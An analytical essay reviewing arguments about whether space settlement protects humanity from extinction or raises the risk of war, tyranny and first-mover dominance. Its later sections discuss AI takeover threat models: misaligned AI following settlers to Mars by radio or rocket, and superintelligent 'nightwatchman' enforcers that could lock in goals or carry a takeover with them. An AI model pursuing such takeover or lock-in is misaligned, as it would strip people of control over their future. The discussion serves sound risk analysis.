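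Long before anyone had tested asteroid deflection, the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro argued against rushing to develop it. Their *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* (1994) accepts that the risk of an impact is real but calls the technology for diverting asteroids "even more dangerous". According to Nautilus' *Should We Really Be Messing with Asteroid Orbits?*, Sagan reasoned that the chance of needing to divert a dangerous asteroid in any 50-year period is about 1 in 10,000, and that the chance of somebody misusing the technology was almost certainly higher. He and Ostro were worried about the mad dictators, terrorists and rivals who feature in scenarios of nuclear war, and they wanted to delay testing.

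Their comparison is hard to rebut because the natural risk is so low. Gottlieb points out that settlements would improve asteroid defence by providing more places to launch interceptors. But Ord estimates the natural risk at one in a million this century, so even a perfect defence would offset only a tiny chance of deliberate attack. Milligan suggests that the danger may be temporary, peaking while people can steer asteroids but have not yet built a dependable defence. That would be a reason to build the tracking system before the mines.

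### The missing comparison

Globus's main complaint is that Deudney never compares a future with settlements to one without them. Without settlements, humanity would still face asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, pandemics and runaway technology, any of which might kill everyone. With thriving settlements elsewhere, Globus argues, humanity would survive most of these catastrophes, and the settlers could bring people and other species back to Earth.

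Globus is right that the comparison is necessary, but he describes only the gain (U × s in the earlier comparison) and not the added risk (W). He complains that Deudney never puts numbers on anything, yet he gives none for the chance that settlement causes a war. He writes that "it's impossible to say" whether settlement would make war more or less likely.

Gottlieb compares several of the dangers with what would happen without settlement. People on Earth will probably alter their bodies with implants and nanotechnology whether or not anyone settles Mars, and distant laboratories might make the research safer. He finds it odd that Deudney expects settlement to loosen restraints on artificial superintelligence, since settlers would know that distance could not protect them from it. He takes the danger of war more seriously and illustrates it with *The Expanse*, a series of novels in which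 people born in the asteroid belt come to see Earth's inhabitants as less than human and bombard them with asteroids.

Gottlieb accepts that settlement would create new and unforeseen harms. He cites the writer Marko Kovic's example of a future in which two billion people on Venus have chronic lung disease after a failed attempt to make the planet habitable, and half a million Martians have wasted muscles and damaged DNA. Gottlieb replies that if these lives are still worth living, most moral theories would prefer a future that includes them. This may be a fair answer about sick settlers, but it doesn't address the danger of an unforeseen weapon.

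### Tyranny, federation and staying home

Gottlieb says little about totalitarian world government, which other critics discuss at length. Deudney thinks that a world government could remain free as long as it had no outside enemies, and that hostile colonies would threaten that freedom. Globus replies that the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany faced no greater threat than Britain or France, and that North and South Korea began in much the same position. These cases show that an outside threat does not always produce tyranny, but it could still make tyranny more likely. Roy suggests that free colonies might restrain a tyrannical world government, which would otherwise face no outside opposition.

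In *Brightening the Skies*, the planetary scientist Ian Crawford (2022) proposes putting the colonies under a federal government from the start. He argues that humanity needs such a government on Earth anyway to deal with nuclear weapons and climate change, and could extend it to colonies as the United States extended its own to new states. A message takes at most about 20 minutes to reach Mars, while one from New Hampshire to Georgia might have taken weeks in 1787. Deudney considers the idea impractical, citing Britain's failed attempts to form a federation with its colonies. Crawford calls that comparison forced, but he acknowledges that the American colonists already thought of themselves as one people before they formed their union. People on Earth do not yet share such an identity, and if Deudney is right about divergence, settlers would move further from one.

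Britain and the colonies it settled have fought each other for about 11 years in four centuries, according to Bayesian Investor's *Book review*, a blogger's critique. This suggests that independence need not lead to constant hostility. But neither side in those wars could have destroyed the other, and even one war in four centuries might be too many if the weapons could ruin a planet.

Several reviewers ask how Deudney would keep people on Earth. Fenwick thinks this could require a coercive apparatus, and that fear of extinction might justify the oppression Deudney wants to prevent. Milligan doubts there is any political way to give up settlement, however great the danger.

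In *Dark Skies*, Deudney replies that something so difficult and dangerous can't be inevitable. This has some force, because a settlement programme would need thousands of launches, which would be nearly impossible to hide and which governments already license. Refusing a licence is ordinary regulation, but stopping China or the United States if either decided to go ahead regardless would take coercion. In a more modest 2023 article, Deudney writes that present choices will not settle the biggest questions. He asks for joint tests of asteroid deflection, shared science bases on the Moon and as little military activity in space as possible, none of which would require policing the whole planet.

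### The Outer Space Treaty and the best sites on the Moon

Kelly and Zach Weinersmith, a biologist and a cartoonist, argue in *A City on Mars* (2023) that the trouble could start on Earth and much earlier, before anyone has raised a child in space. Very little of the Moon is good for a base. The best sites are near the poles, where a few ridges get sunlight for most of the year and are close to permanently dark craters that contain ice. A country that built there first could keep others away without formally claiming any land. The Weinersmiths fear that nuclear-armed rivals would rush to avoid being shut out, and that a confrontation could spread to Earth. Deudney reports that analysts are already running war games about a clash with China over these craters.

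The main legal restraint is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which all the leading space powers have joined. The treaty bars countries from claiming sovereignty over the Moon, Mars or any other celestial body by occupation, use or any other means. Countries may not place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or station them elsewhere in space. They may not build military bases or test weapons on celestial bodies, and they must authorize and supervise what their companies do in space.

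The treaty has no explicit rule about who owns mined ice or metal, though the United States and Luxembourg have passed laws recognizing their companies' ownership. Lawyers also disagree about when a permanent town would amount to an illegal claim on the land beneath it. Countries must show "due regard" for one another's activities, but nobody has settled how large an area a base may ask others to avoid. Conventional weapons in orbit are legal, as are nuclear missiles that only pass through space. Any member can leave the treaty with a year's notice.

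The Weinersmiths want countries to agree on stronger rules and treat space as a commons. They would delay settlement until the law and technology are much better, and then send many people at once. Skran answers that waiting is riskier. He imagines a window in which humanity can settle space. Hurrying makes a difference only if the window is neither so short that humanity dies out whatever it does nor so long that even slow settlement succeeds. Since nobody knows its length, he would hurry. His argument assumes that hurrying would not itself shorten the window, but the Weinersmiths fear that it would.

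Skran's own timetable also supports their case. He expects a self-sustaining civilization in space to take hundreds of years, and says the odds of survival won't improve much until then. But a race for the lunar poles could begin within decades. So settlement might add to the risk of war on Earth for a long time without providing any insurance.

It is uncertain how much rivalry over ice on the Moon would add to the risk of war on Earth. A few craters of ice are worth very little compared with the damage a nuclear war would do, and countries with rival claims in Antarctica have set them aside since the Antarctic Treaty of 1959. That treaty has been easier to keep because nobody has yet found a way to mine there profitably. On the Moon, prestige could matter more than profit, and governments have taken large risks for prestige before.

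### Who controls orbit

Every ship leaving Earth must pass through low orbit. In *Astropolitik* (2002), the American strategist Everett Dolman proposes that the United States leave the Outer Space Treaty, seize military control of low orbit and police the traffic. He would let other countries pass peacefully and would allow property claims in space to encourage commerce. The United States could then decide who settled space and on what terms, which might prevent a scramble for the lunar poles. But China and Russia would have to accept American control over their launches, and trying to impose it could itself start a war.

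Bowen's own book, *War in Space* (2020), instead compares orbit to a coastal zone, close to the fighting on Earth and within reach of weapons based there. Armies depend on satellites to communicate and find targets, so their enemies will attack those satellites, but controlling orbit does not by itself decide a war on the ground. Perkovich, in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes a Pentagon official who thought the most likely trigger for nuclear war was American and Chinese attacks on each other's satellites during a conventional war. On this view, wars on Earth would endanger early settlements. A Moon base waiting for spare parts, for example, would be in danger if a war over Taiwan closed the launch sites or filled low orbit with debris.

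Neither Dolman's theory nor Bowen's covers a self-sufficient Mars. A patrol in low orbit could stop a ship leaving Earth but could do little about factories on another planet, and a colony that no longer needed supplies would not be part of Earth's coast. Both theories concern power among states on Earth, not whether humanity would survive a war between planets. In his review of *Dark Skies*, though, Bowen finds Deudney too pessimistic about extinction, because he thinks settlement would leave humanity's ability to destroy itself much as it is now. He considers tyranny in the settlements all too plausible, since whoever ran one would control its air and water.

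## How advanced AI changes the argument

In 2012, Elon Musk showed Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, around SpaceX's rocket factory. According to *The control key* (2023), an article in *TIME*, Musk said a Mars colony might preserve human consciousness through a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilization. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list. In a December 2023 *New York Times* account, quoted by Gizmodo, Hassabis warned that moving to Mars would save people only if superintelligent machines did not follow them and wipe them out there. Musk reportedly had no answer. He soon invested in DeepMind, partly to learn more about the technology, according to Business Insider.

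### Why distance gives little protection

Misaligned AI is a correlated risk, as Hassabis's objection shows, because it could spread from Earth to a colony. An asteroid hits one planet, and a plague has to travel with people or cargo, but software can travel by radio. Sending a one-terabyte file at 100 megabits a second would take about a day. The AI would need computers to run on, and a town that relied on machines for its air and water would have plenty. An AI that had taken control of Earth could also build rockets and wait for a launch window. It might do so because the settlers could build a rival AI or compete with it for resources.

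Distance would still help with some disasters that involve AI. If terrorists used AI to design a plague, or a faulty AI system set off a nuclear war, nothing left on Earth would pursue survivors in space. Even a slim chance of escaping a hostile superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) could be valuable. If a settlement had a 1 in 100 chance of outliving an AI catastrophe, then on Ord's estimate of the risk from AI, it would reduce the risk of extinction by 1 in 1,000, twenty times the benefit calculated earlier for natural disasters.

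A space settlement would have to be self-sufficient before a catastrophe to help humanity survive it. In a February 2026 post quoted by Bloomberg Government, Elon Musk estimated that a city on Mars was more than twenty years away. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought write that they think AI may well begin to improve itself very rapidly within a decade.

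The investor Peter Thiel says Musk's own position has shifted. He told *The New York Times* in June 2025 that Musk had seen Mars as a political alternative to Earth, but by 2024 had come to believe that "the socialist US government, the woke AI" would follow him there. UnHerd (2025) reports that Thiel traced this change to a conversation in which Hassabis said his AI could follow Musk to Mars. Thiel's story is about escaping a government and a culture, so even if it is accurate, it doesn't show that Musk had given up on Mars as insurance against extinction.

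In July 2026 Musk told a critic in writing that he had "always known" that dangers from Earth would also threaten Mars. This is hard to reconcile with the story of his silence in 2012. Basenor's *Musk on Mars*, a retailer's blog post, explains his reasoning that a six-month journey, possible only every 26 months, would improve the odds of survival without guaranteeing it. It lists rogue AI among the threats that the journey would hinder, but doesn't quote Musk saying so. Musk did name uncontrolled AI in his *Tablet* interview that December.

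The long journey from Earth should help protect a colony from a plague, but probably not from dangerous software, which could arrive by radio. Settlers could refuse programs from Earth or even cut the radio link, but a young colony would depend on Earth for software repairs as much as for spare parts.

### Centuries of growth in a decade

Deudney's advice to wait several centuries assumes that little will happen in space in the meantime, but MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how AI could make that assumption wrong. AI systems that can do research would speed up progress in AI, and then in technology generally. AI-guided robots would next replace human workers in factories, removing the main limit on how fast industry can grow. Robots could then build factories that make more robots. Based on how quickly manufacturers make factories and robots today, Forethought estimates that output could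 double every few years or even every few months. Some living things double in days or weeks, which suggests that faster growth is physically possible.

An economy that grows by 3% a year takes about 230 years to become a thousand times larger, while one that doubles every year takes ten. Centuries of industrial growth could therefore fit into a decade, but diplomacy might not keep up. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that new treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, even with help from very capable AI.

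This growth could stay on Earth at first. People now produce energy equal to about 0.01% of the sunlight reaching Earth, and solar panels on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts could multiply the supply by a hundred. But if energy use doubled every year, it would grow a hundredfold in about seven years.

The first large industry in orbit may be AI itself. Google, SpaceX and Blue Origin are pursuing data centres that run on the near-constant sunlight there. Forethought's *Will we put data centers in space* says this depends on SpaceX's new Starship rocket cutting launch costs to about $100 a kilogram or less, which is under a twentieth of the Falcon 9's price in 2018. Avi Parrack and Moorhouse examined the engineering and doubt that the data centres will reach a meaningful scale before 2030. They consider cooling a smaller obstacle than most people assume.

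Automation would also change who might fight. Torres and Deudney expect wars between populations that have grown apart over generations, but robotic mines would belong to governments and companies on Earth. Some of those governments already distrust each other and have nuclear weapons. A conflict over space could therefore begin without any settlers, much sooner than Torres or Deudney imagines. It could also be more destructive, because countries with a thousand times today's industrial capacity could build far larger nuclear arsenals. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that a full-scale nuclear war today probably wouldn't cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, but that one fought with those larger arsenals would be much more likely to.

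Robots run by advanced AI could dig tunnels and build chip factories on Mars before anyone moved in, so a self-sufficient settlement might take much less than a century. Faster industry would therefore bring forward both the protection a settlement offers against extinction and the danger of war. The danger would probably come first, because building weapons doesn't require a settlement that can feed itself.

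### Whether the first to expand could keep its lead

MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a country or company could turn a temporary lead in technology into permanent dominance by exploiting space first. It might do this without attacking anyone or even making anyone poorer. Their example is Russia, which enlarged its territory fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better weapons, and still benefits from the land.

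The argument assumes that space holds far more usable wealth than Earth. The energy is certainly there, since Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, but using it is harder. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions the difficulty of sending power and data between planets and the constant damage from radiation, and doubts that these conditions favour permanent dominance by anyone.

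The leader must also stay ahead. If two powers grow at the same rate and one is L years ahead, with output doubling every T years, the leader's output is

2^(L/T)

times its rival's. A one-year lead is worth a factor of 4,096 if output doubles every month, but only about 1.4 if it doubles every two years. The gap widens further if growth keeps accelerating, and narrows if the rival can buy or copy the leader's machines. The same arithmetic applies on Earth. A country whose robots doubled every month might dominate the world before its first asteroid mine opened, in which case space would add little.

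Even a large lead wouldn't be permanent unless the leader could keep others out. In *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, listed in Forethought's research, Jordan Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse distinguish "soft" lock-out, such as occupying the best orbits and lunar sites, from "hard" lock-out by force. They give about an 85% chance that growth in space would bring the first mover a big lead that others could still overcome, and about a 5% chance that it would bring a decisive strategic advantage. These are subjective estimates, but they make permanent dominance look much less likely than the original warning might suggest.

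Hard lock-out is at least technically conceivable. In notes to a November 2026 podcast, Forethought says that SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once Starship is flying. The American missile defence programme Golden Dome also calls for satellites that can shoot down a missile while its engines are still burning, and these might be able to shoot down a rival's cargo rocket too. FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) says that the US Air Force set up a programme for such interceptors in 1961, and that the Reagan administration's version, Brilliant Pebbles, closely resembled the current plan. Neither earlier programme put an interceptor into service. Rivals could respond by jamming or hacking the satellites, blinding them with lasers or attacking launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but hold back from using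 it.

It is also unclear whether rivals would let one country take so much. Stone argues that a superpower could not convincingly threaten nuclear war, and its own destruction, just to get a share of the galaxy. That seems right if the expansion is peaceful. But interceptors able to stop cargo rockets might also stop nuclear missiles, and a government about to lose its deterrent would have a much stronger reason to fight. It might strike before the interceptor system was complete, even if it saw only a 5% chance of permanent subjection.

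Other stars would be harder to win back. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever arrived first could keep them indefinitely. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the Sun emits enough energy in less than a minute to accelerate ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light. Each probe would carry the information and machinery to start a civilization. The energy needed equals roughly nine million years of the world's present consumption, so nobody could launch such a fleet without first building an enormous industry in the solar system, and rivals would have time to notice.

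### An enforcer in every colony

Torres's case against interstellar peace depends on the claim that no Leviathan could act quickly enough across such distances. AI might solve this by letting a government act locally in each settlement. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that constitutions and scriptures have helped institutions last for centuries because people can copy the texts exactly. An AI system's goals could be copied in the same way, together with the ability to act on them. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that such systems could run institutions that pursue the same goals for millions of years or longer.

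Oscar Delaney and Mia Taylor of Forethought have worked out how this might apply to space. Every probe leaving the solar system would have to carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman", named after the minimal state that only protects people from force and fraud. The nightwatchman would stay more powerful than anyone else in the colony. It would watch heavy industry and any new AI, and stop probes from leaving without a copy of itself. Its rules would forbid taking what belongs to others, creating suffering on an astronomical scale, and running experiments that might destroy the universe. They could also limit wasteful races for new territory. Otherwise the colonists could govern themselves.

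If this worked, it would answer Torres's objection about delay, because the enforcer would be there before anyone built a weapon. It would also ease the security dilemma, because two worlds would not need to understand each other's intentions if each knew that the other's nightwatchman would prevent an attack. But each would have to trust that a machine many light-years away was still working, and a single probe launched without a nightwatchman could found a colony that the arrangement didn't cover.

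AI could also help governments on Earth make binding commitments. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two countries programming their automated armies to obey a treaty, or making irrevocable promises to retaliate. A promise to retaliate would strengthen deterrence, but it would be dangerous if the victim of an attack could not tell who was responsible, as Torres fears.

However, a mistake could become permanent. If the nightwatchmen's rules were too broad, they could prevent moral and political progress, and if the rules were too easy to change, someone could rewrite them for personal advantage. If the nightwatchmen were identical, a shared flaw would affect every colony at once. Varying the designs would reduce that danger but make it more likely that at least one was faulty. Delaney and Taylor would probably oppose their own proposal if nobody could guarantee that the machines would enforce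 only the narrow code. They suggest switching the nightwatchmen off once the expansion of the universe has carried galaxies out of one another's reach, although this would leave no nightwatchmen to prevent cruelty within a galaxy.

The proposal therefore depends on solving AI alignment, the same problem that made Mars poor insurance. If the nightwatchman were misaligned, the settlers would carry an AI takeover with them. The technology would also serve a tyrant just as well, since a ruler with loyal robot soldiers would no longer need human supporters and could send copies of the regime to every new world.

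MacAskill doesn't treat this kind of permanence as certain. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the future could be, mostly through causes other than extinction or AI takeover. On that estimate, decisions made in the coming decades would settle much about the future but leave most of it open.

### Who would build dangerous AI

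Deudney fears that settlements beyond Earth's control would build superintelligence that governments on Earth had restricted. Gottlieb replies that such AI will probably come before any settlement able to build it. The forecasts above support him, and a colony that makes its own advanced chips is probably much further off than the first city on Mars.

This answers the fear that settlers would be the first to build dangerous AI, but not the fear that they might build it later. If countries agreed to restrict the most capable systems, they would probably enforce the agreement by monitoring chip factories and large data centres. A Mars colony with its own factories could ignore the agreement, and inspectors would need months to get there. Data centres in Earth orbit are a smaller worry, because the Outer Space Treaty already requires governments to supervise their companies in space, and other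 countries could destroy a satellite that threatened them. Deudney's point is therefore strongest if humanity survives the first superintelligent systems by keeping them under strict control.

### Making rules before anyone has won

Researchers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, have proposed agreeing on rules before the race begins. *Space governance*, Moorhouse's profile for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, recommends deciding in advance how to allocate property in space or settle disputes over it, and how to restrict weapons there. It suggests that falling launch costs and growing security worries may make this an unusually good time to influence the rules.

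The options range from bans on owning certain resources to requirements for international approval. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* adds non-binding agreements between countries, like the American-led Artemis Accords on exploring the Moon. MacAskill and Moorhouse would also require broad international consent for any mission beyond the solar system. Such rules could reduce conflict because nobody needs to rush for an asteroid that the first arrival can't keep. They would also make a breach obvious, so other countries might act while they still could. And a delay would give people time to consult more capable AI about how to share out the stars.

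Some of the rules could take effect only when needed. One suggested trigger is the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. If it then doubled every year while Earth's economy stood still, it would catch up in less than seven years. A difficult treaty might take about that long to negotiate, so the rules would have to be complete before the trigger. By common estimates, satellite services and other space business already amount to about half a percent of the world economy, so the drafters would need to say which activities count.

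One objection is that a country powerful enough to dominate space could ignore any treaty it had signed. The Hoover Institution, an American think tank, points out that the Outer Space Treaty has no enforcement mechanism, and expects the first country with a lasting presence on the Moon to have outsized power over the rules there. China and Russia plan a base near the lunar south pole by 2035. The treaty has nonetheless lasted nearly sixty years almost unchanged, though it has never had to stop a country from taking something enormously valuable.

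MacAskill and Moorhouse's best answer is for the United States and China to agree to share the resources before either knows which of them will lead. While the outcome is uncertain, both should prefer a guaranteed 20% to a 20% chance of everything, because the first share of such wealth would be worth far more to them than the last. Once one of them has won, it no longer has this reason to share. A deal made now would still need some way to hold the winner to it, and the AI enforcers that might do so don't yet exist.

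National law could come sooner than an international agreement. A commenter on *Space governance problem profile* argues that American policy is easier to influence than a broad agreement, and may matter more because the United States leads in space. Congress could make limits on resource claims a condition of every launch licence. That would bind SpaceX at once but not China, and a later Congress could repeal the limits when they began to cost American companies money.
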